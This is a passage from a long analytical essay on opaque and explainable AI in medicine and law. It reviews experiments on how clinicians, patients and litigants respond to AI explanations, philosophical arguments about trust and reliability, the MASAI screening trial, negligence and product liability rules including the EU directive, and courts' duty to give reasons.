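Radiologists who read the model's reasoning steps repeated its wrong diagnoses much less often than those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses, but about as often as those who saw a diagnosis alone. There is therefore little sign that the steps helped radiologists catch errors they would otherwise have missed. The list may have been harmful because five options look complete, so a radiologist stops thinking of others.

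Some of the benefit may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its steps and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. The advantage was no longer significant among cases in which every format was equally right or wrong, but this restriction also removed cases in which the advice could have made the most difference.

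The quality of the reasoning mattered little. Radiologists who read the steps agreed with a correct diagnosis slightly more often when the steps contained mistakes. The percentages include cases that the radiologists would have diagnosed the same way without AI, so they do not measure *c* and *w*. The radiologists found all the formats about equally helpful, so their opinions would have been a poor guide to which format improved their accuracy. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists.

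In another experiment, doctors seemed to do best when AI gave a prediction without an explanation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed photographs of skin conditions to 153 primary care physicians and asked for up to three diagnoses in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and a prediction with an explanation written by a language model raised it by 17.7, though the difference between the two could be due to chance.

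The AI's wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the physicians caught the AI's errors, but their accuracy may have held up because they had few correct diagnoses to lose. They were right in about one case in nine, and replacing their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would not lower their score. A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise helps, because the students deferred to the AI more on the same task.

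*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. Averages can also hide differences between people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues studied a system that estimates the age of a fetus from an image, and found that explanations affected trust, reliance and performance differently from one clinician to another.

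Researchers disagree about when doctors should see an AI's advice. Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis first, because physicians who saw the AI's answer and a written explanation at the start were 19 percentage points more likely to defer to it completely. But the order made no significant difference to final accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnosis and late ones barely did. The better order may depend on how much more accurate the AI is than the doctor. An independent first opinion is a valuable check on an AI that is only slightly better. But if the AI is right in 98 cases out of 100, a doctor who has already committed to another answer may be too reluctant to give it up.

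### Patients and the illusion of understanding

Patients rarely have the medical knowledge to check a diagnosis, whether it comes from a doctor or an AI, but they have tended to prefer human doctors. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge found that people were less willing to use medical services from AI than from a human provider, partly because they expected AI to overlook what was unique about them.

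Opacity seems to be one reason people are reluctant to use medical algorithms, even though a doctor's reasoning is also hidden from the patient. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (2021), Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge asked people to rate how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm identifies skin cancer, then to describe the process and rate their understanding again. Describing it lowered people's ratings more for the doctor than for the algorithm. People had overestimated how well they understood the doctor, an error the researchers call an illusion of understanding. A brief explanation of how the algorithm worked made people more willing to use it.

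Part of the preference for human doctors seems to rest on a mistake. But other doctors can at least check a doctor's thinking. A brief account of an algorithm made it feel familiar to patients, much as the doctor already did, but they could not use the account to work out whether the algorithm was right about them.

These experiments took place before chatbots became common, and many patients have since overcome their reluctance. A poll by the health research organisation KFF, cited by Digital Health Insights, found that one in three people now use AI for advice on their physical or mental health. Heavier users trust it more, though the poll cannot establish which leads to the other. Health professionals seem more hesitant. *Not someone, but something* (Beger, 2025) cites a review in which more than 60% were reluctant to use AI tools because of concerns about transparency and data security.

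A fluent explanation can create the same illusion about AI for people without medical training. Xu and colleagues also asked 623 members of the public to decide whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without AI, and the AI was always right about 10 of them. Accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it, still below the AI's 83.3%. The explanations also changed accuracy.

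| What people saw with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI's confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map of the photograph | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Explanation written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. One would expect this if the explanations made people more likely to follow the AI without making them better at telling when it was right. Compared with a plain prediction, the written explanation gained 4.8 points when the AI was right and lost 6.5 when it was wrong. It had the best overall result only because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If the gain and loss were the same for other systems, the written explanation would do better than a plain prediction whenever the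 AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

In one example, the AI misclassified a harmless but unusual mole as melanoma, and the language model, given this prediction, justified it by writing that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, so the explanation sounded medically sensible. Xu and colleagues suggest that readable explanations like this give people an "illusion of understanding", and that naming a feature such as an irregular border can lead them to see it in an ambiguous photograph. They concede that their instructions to the model may have made it sound especially confident.

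The written explanations would have scored higher on average accuracy, so a company that tested its product this way might reasonably have chosen them. But people who used them were also more confident in their wrong answers, and a patient who feels sure that a melanoma is harmless may never see a doctor. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a better aim for such tools, which is to help patients arrive at an appointment knowing what remains uncertain and what they want to ask.

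### Litigants who receive an explanation

According to ResponseSource's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine receiving an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI. The researchers told one group how the AI worked, told another how it had reached its recommendation, and gave a control group no explanation.

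On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional confidence in the process rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. Explanations seemed to increase trust mostly by making people feel that the court respected them.

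These changes are large, but they start from a low level. If the scale runs from 1 to 7, with a midpoint of 4, explanations moved people from distrusting the process to being roughly neutral about it. On average, they still leaned towards appealing. The comparison was with no explanation at all, and people were responding to an imagined loss that had no real consequences for them.

The press release does not mention any variation in whether the ruling was correct or the explanation was true, so the study shows that explanations raise trust but not whether the court deserved it. If a court wanted its explanations to expose mistakes, they would need to discourage appeals against correct rulings and encourage appeals against wrong ones. Doctors similarly have to tell good AI advice from bad.

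An explanation that discourages all appeals equally, whether the ruling was right or wrong, would make a court look more legitimate but leave more of its errors uncorrected. Suppose 100 people lose their cases and 10 of the rulings are wrong. If half of the people with correct rulings and half of those with wrong ones appeal, five wrong rulings reach a higher court. If explanations reduce the share to 40% in both groups, only four do.

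The general account of how the AI worked is the more worrying explanation. It reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as the account of the particular recommendation did, but a court could attach the same general description to every ruling, right or wrong. Litigants might learn something useful from it about the system's usual accuracy, but it could not help them discover that their own ruling was wrong.

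### Whether anyone can trust an AI system

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. In one example, a burglar notices that a homeowner is out from nine to seven every Monday and plans a burglary around her absence. The burglar relies on the homeowner to leave but does not trust her. In the court study, trust meant confidence in the process, which is closer to what Hatherley calls reliance.

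On one account, trust depends on goodwill, which Hatherley argues AI cannot have because it has no motives. Hatherley quotes the philosopher Russell Hardin, who would not trust an automaton "even if it were programmed to discover and attempt to serve my interests", though he might rely on it heavily. Hardin had therefore already considered a case similar to today's language models, which may make Hatherley's claim seem less obvious because companies train them to be helpful.

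On another account, trust creates an obligation, and a person who fails to meet it deserves blame. If an AI system misses a disease and the patient dies, people would blame the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital, because blaming the system would make no sense. This argument does not depend on what goes on inside the system, so it is harder to dispute as models become more sophisticated.

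Hatherley thinks that patients' inability to trust AI would become a practical problem if AI became better than doctors at diagnosis and choosing treatments. Patients can trust a doctor who uses a thermometer because the doctor still makes the judgement. But doctors would have a duty to bring their judgements into line with those of a superior AI. Patients would then depend on something they could not trust, and their relationship with their doctors would become shallower.

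That conclusion seems too pessimistic. A family doctor who sends a patient to a specialist also defers to a better judge, and the patient may trust the family doctor more for it. A doctor who defers to AI can still choose the system carefully, notice when a patient is unlike those it was tested on, and put the patient's interests first. But the patient does lose a specialist who could be asked to defend the diagnosis and would be to blame for a careless one.

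Another reply is that patients should trust the people and organisations around the AI. Beger points out that patients already trust doctors they barely know because of the profession behind them. A hospital, a manufacturer and a regulator could together provide similar backing for AI. This does not contradict Hatherley, who deliberately discusses only trust between individuals, so a patient can accept that nobody can trust the program and still trust the hospital that uses it.

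The reply works better for obligation than for goodwill. A hospital can owe duties to its patients and take the blame for failing them, but it is less clear that it can care about them. The hospital also has to be answerable in practice. Beger warns that responsibility for medical AI can be spread across developers, regulators, institutions and users until nobody is clearly in charge. If that happens, a patient who trusts the hospital is mistaken about what it will do when the system is wrong.

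## Acting on unexplained advice in medicine

An AI system's record of being right gives a doctor a reason to act on its advice, even if nobody can explain the advice. Philosophers disagree about whether that reason is good enough, and lawyers about who should pay if the advice is wrong.

### Treatments that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine depends on explanations much less than critics of opaque AI assume. For nearly a century, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain without understanding how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. In both cases, there was better evidence that the drug worked than for any theory about why.

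London also thinks that convincing explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London concludes that hospitals should choose AI systems for their proven accuracy, and calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". If an opaque system missed 5 cancers in every 100 and a transparent one missed 8, a hospital that chose the transparent system would have to say what benefit to patients justified missing three more cancers in every 100.

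London would restrict an AI system to the tasks on which researchers have tested it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. A good score would not be enough to justify acting on the system's advice. Researchers would also have to compare it with current care in prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and hospitals would have to keep auditing it afterwards.

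The comparison between unexplained AI advice and drugs whose mechanism is unknown is only partly convincing. Every lithium tablet contains the same compound, and doctors know its side effects and can measure its level in the blood even if they do not know how it works. An AI system gives different advice to each patient, its developer can change it with an update, and a wrong diagnosis may look the same as a right one.

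One of London's own examples also shows what an explanation can add. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low risk, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the extra care kept many of them alive. London replies that the model was right about the risk under the care patients usually received, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs intensive care. But a test on old records would not have exposed that mistake, since those patients did survive. A prospective trial might have exposed it only after doctors had sent asthma patients home and some had died. Someone who could see what the model had learned about asthma would have had a reason not to start the trial.

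### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, try to establish when a doctor is justified in believing an opaque system. They doubt that explanations can justify this belief. If a second program draws a heat map to show why the system called a mole malignant, the doctor has to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque.

They propose computational reliabilism, under which the doctor's belief is justified if a reliable process produced the result. A doctor can believe a program's chemotherapy dose, for example, if the program is a reliable way of calculating doses. In their definition, a reliable system satisfies

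Pr(next results trustworthy, given a reliable system) > Pr(next results trustworthy, given that earlier success was luck)

Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence that a system is reliable. Developers can check its output against known solutions and experimental data, and test whether its results depend on an arbitrary feature of the model. They can also look at its record of success and failure in use, and ask experts to judge it. Durán and Jongsma accept that making the system's workings more visible would add to this evidence, but do not think it could replace the rest.

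The inequality does not set a minimum level of reliability. A program that gave the right dose 60% of the time would satisfy it if guessing were right 50% of the time, and no oncologist should use such a program. How reliable a system has to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Reliability also varies between hospitals. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital, so a good record at one hospital does not justify a doctor at another in relying on the system.

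Expert judgement is the weakest of the four for a superhuman system. Experts can confirm that the system is right when they agree with it, but its advantage lies in the cases where they disagree. Outcomes have to settle those cases, so the system's record of success and failure matters much more than the experts' approval.

Durán and Jongsma do not claim that a doctor who is justified in believing a result is also justified in acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby is at high risk of sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics at once for safety. Another waits for symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both believe the prediction, but the algorithm cannot determine which risk they should take.

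Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, and they stress the gap between believing a result and acting on it. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that their critics' main worry was the use of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency. The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest, because both accept that a doctor needs more than reliability to decide what to do. They differ mainly over how much of the remaining guidance an explanation could provide.

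### Whether this patient is typical

A system that is accurate on average can still work badly for some patients. Suppose a system is right for 95% of patients overall, including 97% of the nine in ten who resemble the people in its training data but only 77% of everyone else. A doctor who is right 85% of the time should defer to it for typical patients and rely on their own judgement for unusual ones. A doctor who knows only the 95% figure would see reason to defer for every patient.

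Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, points out that doctors vary, so a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the specialist treating a particular patient. Berz also cites tests in which machine-learning models of a kind widely used in hospitals failed to recognise up to two-thirds of critical injuries and performed badly on patients with abnormal vital signs. A model can miss such cases and still have an excellent overall score, because most patients in the data are not critically ill.

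Testing each group separately helps less when groups are small, because they provide little evidence. If a trial has 1,000 patients and 1% of them have a rare condition, it tests the system on only ten patients with that condition. Even if the system is right about all ten, that proves little, because a system that was right 75% of the time would do the same in about 6% of such trials (0.75¹⁰).

Opacity also makes bias harder to find. Auditors can compare a system's errors across groups, but only if they think to check a particular group and the hospital has recorded who belongs to it. The same is true of human doctors, but a biased doctor sees a limited number of patients, while a hospital chain could use the same biased model in every emergency department.

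Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, answer London by his own standard of benefit to patients. A system benefits patients only through what doctors and patients do with its output, so a less accurate system that people interpret well could save more lives. Suppose doctors who are right 80% of the time on their own follow an opaque system with 95% accuracy in half of their cases, chosen without regard to whether the system is right. They will be right 87.5% of the time. If they instead follow an interpretable system with 90% accuracy in nine cases out of ten, they will be right 89% of the time.

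This is a good reply where doctors ignore opaque systems and use transparent ones well. But experiments on explanations have given such mixed results that a hospital cannot assume doctors do either. It would have to test doctors with each system, which is what London recommends.

### Consent and the patient's own values

A patient can consent to an operation without understanding the chemistry of the anaesthetic. Berz argues that patients don't need a technical account of an AI system either, but that doctors should tell them when it plays a meaningful role in their diagnosis or treatment. English law already requires doctors to disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. Berz thinks that a system's known lower accuracy for people like the patient may count as a material risk.

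Berz suggests that the duty to disclose may not arise if nobody has tested the system on the patient's group. On its own, that rule would give hospitals a reason not to test, since they would then have nothing to disclose. Berz partly addresses this problem by arguing that relying on a system that nobody has validated for the patient's group could itself be negligent.

Some critics worry that AI could make medicine more paternalistic. A system that ranks cancer treatments by how long patients survive might put aggressive chemotherapy first, even for patients who would prefer a shorter life with less suffering. Durán and Jongsma reply that the problem is the lack of choice, which opacity does not cause. A transparent system could impose the same ranking, and an opaque one could list several treatments, with their risks and side effects, for doctor and patient to discuss.

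A patient choosing between treatments mostly needs facts about the treatments. Opacity matters more when the system makes a personal prediction, such as that a drug that usually fails will work for this patient. A patient deciding whether to endure the side effects would want to know what makes their case an exception. If nobody can explain that, the doctor can at least tell them how often such predictions have come true.

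### What trials and monitoring can establish

The MASAI trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, whose final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026, is the kind of test London had in mind. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, and two radiologists read those in the highest risk category while one radiologist read the rest.

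Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include tumours that screening missed, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Allowing for chance, the true rate with AI could have been from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so they could conclude that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse.

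Nobody in the trial had to know why the AI gave a mammogram the score it did. But radiologists made every final decision, so the trial does not show that the AI could work alone. The researchers tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country, and had no data on race or ethnicity. Some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the women who had them, and it would take many more years to find out whether fewer women died. The results show how well radiologists using the AI did for women in general, but they cannot show a woman whether the AI is right about her own mammogram.

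Once a system is in use, monitoring can reveal that its accuracy has fallen, perhaps because of an update or a change in the patients. Monitoring is better at finding false alarms than missed diseases. A biopsy soon corrects a false alarm, but doctors rarely test patients whom the system has called healthy, so a missed tumour may go undetected for years. A hospital still needs a trial to estimate how patients would have fared under a different treatment, and a trial gives an answer only for groups.

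### A negligence claim, step by step

Even a well-tested system will harm someone eventually. Berz imagines a doctor who uses an AI tool designed to detect brain tumours early. The tool misses a tumour, the doctor orders no further tests, and the harm is irreversible by the time anyone discovers the mistake. To win a negligence claim, the patient has to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and an injury caused by the breach.

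A doctor's duty to the patient is rarely in dispute, but a software developer's may be. Black's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* describes *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a US case about software for preventing heart disease. The court held that the developer owed no duty of care for interpreting scans or making diagnoses, because the licence left final responsibility for both with the clinic.

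The standard of care determines what the doctor should have done. Under the English case *Bolam* (1957), doctors are not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts their practice as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must be logically defensible. Berz argues that better average accuracy does not by itself oblige a doctor to follow an AI system. The obligation could arise only if regulators had approved the system, a body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) had endorsed it, it suited the patient, and the doctor could understand in clinical terms why it gave its advice. Doctors who departed from its advice would then have to explain why.

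Berz's requirement that doctors understand the advice is the hardest to meet. Berz suggests that methods such as LIME and SHAP could satisfy it, but Günther and colleagues proved that these methods can reveal very little about a complex system. Doctors might never have a duty to follow the most accurate systems if courts took the requirement seriously, and it would protect nobody if courts accepted any chart of important features. Berz also excludes generative AI, so the argument does not directly cover the language models that outperformed doctors in Boston.

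To prove a breach, the patient has to show that the doctor acted unreasonably. That is easy if the doctor used the tool on a kind of patient its instructions excluded, or ignored obvious symptoms. It is much harder if the tool simply gave the wrong answer. Nobody can see the tool's reasoning, so the patient cannot point to a flaw in it and the doctor cannot show that it was sound. Berz suggests that in grave cases, the lack of a visible rationale may itself oblige the doctor to investigate further. This would protect patients, but it would also lead to many unnecessary scans for people the tool had correctly cleared.

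A patient who proves a breach can still lose on causation. English courts ask whether the breach more likely than not caused the harm. If ordinary tests would have found only 40% of such tumours in time, the patient loses, because the doctor would probably have missed this one anyway. The patient would win if the figure were 60%.

To claim against the developer, the patient must link the mistake to something the developer did carelessly, such as training the tool on poor data. The review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* identifies opacity as an obstacle to proving this link. Statistics could sometimes take the place of an explanation. Suppose the tool that missed a patient's tumour misses 10 of every 100 such tumours, while a carefully trained tool would miss 4. Six of the ten missed tumours would be due to carelessness, so there is a 60% chance that this patient's was one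 of them. If the tool missed only 6 of every 100, the chance would be one in three. But Berz notes that English courts have been reluctant to accept statistics about groups instead of direct proof. The patient would also have to get the figures from the developer or hospital.

### Liability for following and for overriding

Doctors risk being sued whether they follow an AI system or override it. Few malpractice cases involving AI have reached court, so researchers have studied the risk by asking members of the public to act as jurors in hypothetical cases.

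In a 2025 experiment described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality on a scan. In a case involving a brain bleed, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned, 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Disagreeing with the AI therefore hurt the radiologist much more than agreeing with it helped.

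When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI wrongly called a scan normal reduced support for the patient from half to a third. The lead author, Michael Bernstein, thinks people assume AI is infallible, and that once they learn it isn't, they sympathize more with radiologists who contradict it. That doesn't explain this result, because these radiologists had agreed with the AI. If the error rate was low, participants may have thought it more reasonable to rely on the AI when it called a scan normal.

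The order of events also affects how people assign blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment in which 282 people considered a radiologist who dismissed an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75% decided that the radiologist had not met the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both cases, so the participants apparently gave credit for an independent judgement even though it was wrong. Hospitals could reduce their legal risk by requiring two readings, but they would have to pay for the extra time.

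An AI system may recommend a treatment that departs from standard care. Some legal scholars predicted that doctors would not follow such advice for fear of being sued. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on 2,000 US adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

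The participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who got worse after a doctor chose her dose of chemotherapy. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The average ratings were as follows.

| Dose the physician gave | AI's advice | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
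| Standard | Different dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Different dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Among US adults, the rating rose by 0.42 points when the AI had recommended the dose given, whether or not that dose was standard, and by 0.29 points when the dose was standard. Physicians were therefore safest giving standard care that the AI also recommended. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, all three groups gave similar ratings for following the advice and for rejecting it. German physicians were the most lenient raters, and they rated a non-standard dose much more favourably when the AI had recommended it.

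Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily discourage doctors from following AI. The evidence is limited, because every participant read the same story about one drug dose, and even the lowest-rated decision scored above the middle of the scale. The researchers also counted ratings as equivalent if they differed by less than half a standard deviation, or roughly 0.8 points for US adults, which is larger than any difference in the US column.

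The experiments suggest that the law pushes doctors towards agreeing with AI. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology studies, says that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with the AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". The patient then has to undergo follow-up tests that the radiologist thinks are unnecessary. If the AI is much more accurate than the radiologist, this pressure may improve care overall, as the arithmetic of overriding suggests. But the pressure applies to inaccurate systems too, unless jurors learn how often the AI is wrong.

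### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. It seems unfair to blame them for its behaviour and makes no sense to blame the machine, so nobody is responsible.

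Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already take responsibility for machines they do not fully understand, such as MRI scanners. They know enough to use a scanner properly, and can answer for the decision to use it. This argument works well for a doctor who chose an AI system carelessly or used it on the wrong patient, but less well for one who did everything right and received a bad answer from a good system. Engineers who build MRI scanners can usually explain a faulty image, whereas nobody may be able to explain the AI's mistake.

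The doctor in that case may not deserve any blame, but the patient still needs compensation. The law can require a company or insurer to pay without finding anyone at fault, so an injured patient can be compensated even when no one is morally responsible. Berz suggests no-fault compensation schemes for areas of medicine where tracing an error to anyone is practically impossible.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was concerned about the opposite problem, in which people blame someone who had little control. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. A radiologist who has to sign hundreds of AI readings a day, without time to check them properly, might be in this position. A licence like HeartWise's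 can have a similar effect, because the clinic keeps legal responsibility even if its doctors have come to depend on the software.

Both problems can arise in the same hospital. Duffourc and Gerke (2024), in *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era*, note that AI tools range from autonomous systems that diagnose diabetic eye disease to general chatbots that answer health questions. If an autonomous system makes the diagnosis, there may be no doctor to blame. Having a doctor merely sign the result would give patients someone to blame but would not make them safer.

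### What doctors should not delegate

Two physicians, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, argue that a doctor is genuinely responsible for a decision only if the doctor "still reasons about the decision and holds a stake in its outcome". UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but argue that doctors must keep the job of deciding what to do next, which means choosing the risks a particular patient should accept and answering for the result.

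The radiologist who signs hundreds of readings has a large stake in the outcome but no opportunity to reason about it, and so fails this test. To pass, a hospital would have to give its doctors time to think and the authority to disagree.

Parsons and Rodman are most persuasive about treatment. Clinical trials often exclude people with several illnesses, and patients may have goals the trials did not measure. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine," they write, and someone has to be accountable for that decision. In a framework described by Advisory Board (2026), the American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society also count clinical judgement and accountability among physicians' lasting responsibilities, but they say the aim is not to preserve every task physicians perform today.

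Parsons and Rodman also argue that a doctor who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". This is true, but the difference may not always help the patient. As Baird warns, a radiologist who fears being sued may order a scan to protect themselves.

Others think doctors should delegate far more to AI. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports on an article in the medical journal *JAMA* whose authors include the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel. They argue that AI already outperforms physicians at diagnosing, prescribing and managing chronic disease, and that keeping people involved may eventually make results worse.

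If they are right about accuracy, a hospital might have to choose between better outcomes and having a doctor who is fully responsible for each decision. It could avoid part of this conflict by having the AI estimate what each treatment would probably do and letting the doctor and patient decide which outcome they want. Someone would still have to answer for the estimates, and the hospital that chose the system and the company that built it are better placed to do so than the doctor.

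### Adverse inferences from missing records

Patients who sue a hospital or company often lack the evidence they need because the defendant controls it. Berz proposes that courts address this with an existing rule called adverse inference. If a defendant had a duty to keep a record and did not, the court may assume that the record would have helped the patient.

In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had not taken required noise measurements, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably and the employer's with scepticism. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the court refused to draw an inference from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. Whether a court will draw an inference from a missing record therefore depends on whether someone had a duty to keep such records and whether the record is the kind of evidence the duty was meant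 to preserve.

Berz wants the rule to ensure that a party who uses a black box cannot "hide inside it". In the brain tumour case, the rule would encourage the hospital to record what the tool received, what it reported, and how the doctor weighed its result against the symptoms. If the hospital deleted these records, the court could infer that the doctor had ignored a warning sign.

The proposal deals with missing records, but opacity can remain when the records are complete. A hospital could give the patient's lawyers every input and output, and they might still not know why the tool missed the tumour. The court would then have no missing records from which to draw an inference. The mistake would not prove carelessness either, since even well-validated systems sometimes produce false negatives. Records can also disappear before anyone sues, because the EU's minimum period for keeping automatic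 logs from high-risk systems is only six months.

Developers of medical AI may design its records to protect themselves. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, analyses systems that act as doctors in their own right. Chan argues that the best liability rule depends on whether the medical record can distinguish the AI's mistakes from the natural course of the disease and from patients' failure to follow advice. If it can, courts can make the developer pay for the AI's errors. If it cannot, payments meant to discipline the developer would also insure patients against their own carelessness. But the developer may control what goes into the record. For example, a system could end every piece of advice with a warning to see a doctor, so that the record always seemed to show that the patient had ignored a warning.

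### The EU's Product Liability Directive

A patient who cannot prove that anyone was careless may still have a claim if the product was defective. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) notes that AI and other software now count as products. The patient still has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them.

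Linklaters' *The Product Liability Directive* lists disclosure rights and presumptions of defect and causation among the main changes. If a patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not comply, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury.

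A further presumption helps patients who have received evidence but cannot use it. If technical or scientific complexity would still make it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, the patient only has to show that it is likely. The court must then presume it, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. The directive's introductory text gives machine learning as an example of complex technology and mentions patients who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally.

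In the brain tumour case, the patient could ask for the tool's test results. If they showed that it missed far more tumours in patients of a certain age than the developer had claimed, the court might find a defect likely and presume the rest. The patient could then win compensation even if nobody found out why the tool missed this tumour. The presumption will help patients more in some countries than in others. German judges must normally be convinced of a fact, so having to show only that a defect is likely makes a patient's task considerably easier. It makes less difference in Ireland, where civil courts already decide on the balance of probabilities.

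A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Nobody is entitled to expect a diagnostic tool to find every tumour, so a wrong answer is not necessarily a defect. If the tool performed as advertised and missed 2% of tumours, a patient whose tumour it missed might have no claim against the manufacturer. The directive also does not cover a doctor's own mistakes, so patients would still need to bring a negligence claim for those under national law.

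The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) gives the start date as 10 December, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that the EU has corrected the wording. Member states must pass laws implementing the directive by 9 December, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reported in June that many were behind. In a country that misses the deadline, patients generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

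Systems already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, which were written long before hospitals used machine learning. According to Jones Day, a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new directive. Developers update AI systems often, so patients and manufacturers may argue about which version of a program was running on the day of the diagnosis.

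## The duty of courts to give reasons

A clinical trial can show that an opaque system treats patients well. Chesterman argues in *AI’s “Black Box” Problem* that courts cannot justify their decisions in the same way, because they have to assess each case individually and because the legitimacy of some decisions depends on how the court reached them. The loser of a contract dispute has no later outcome to check the decision against, and can assess it only by the reasons the judge gives.

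### What reasons are for

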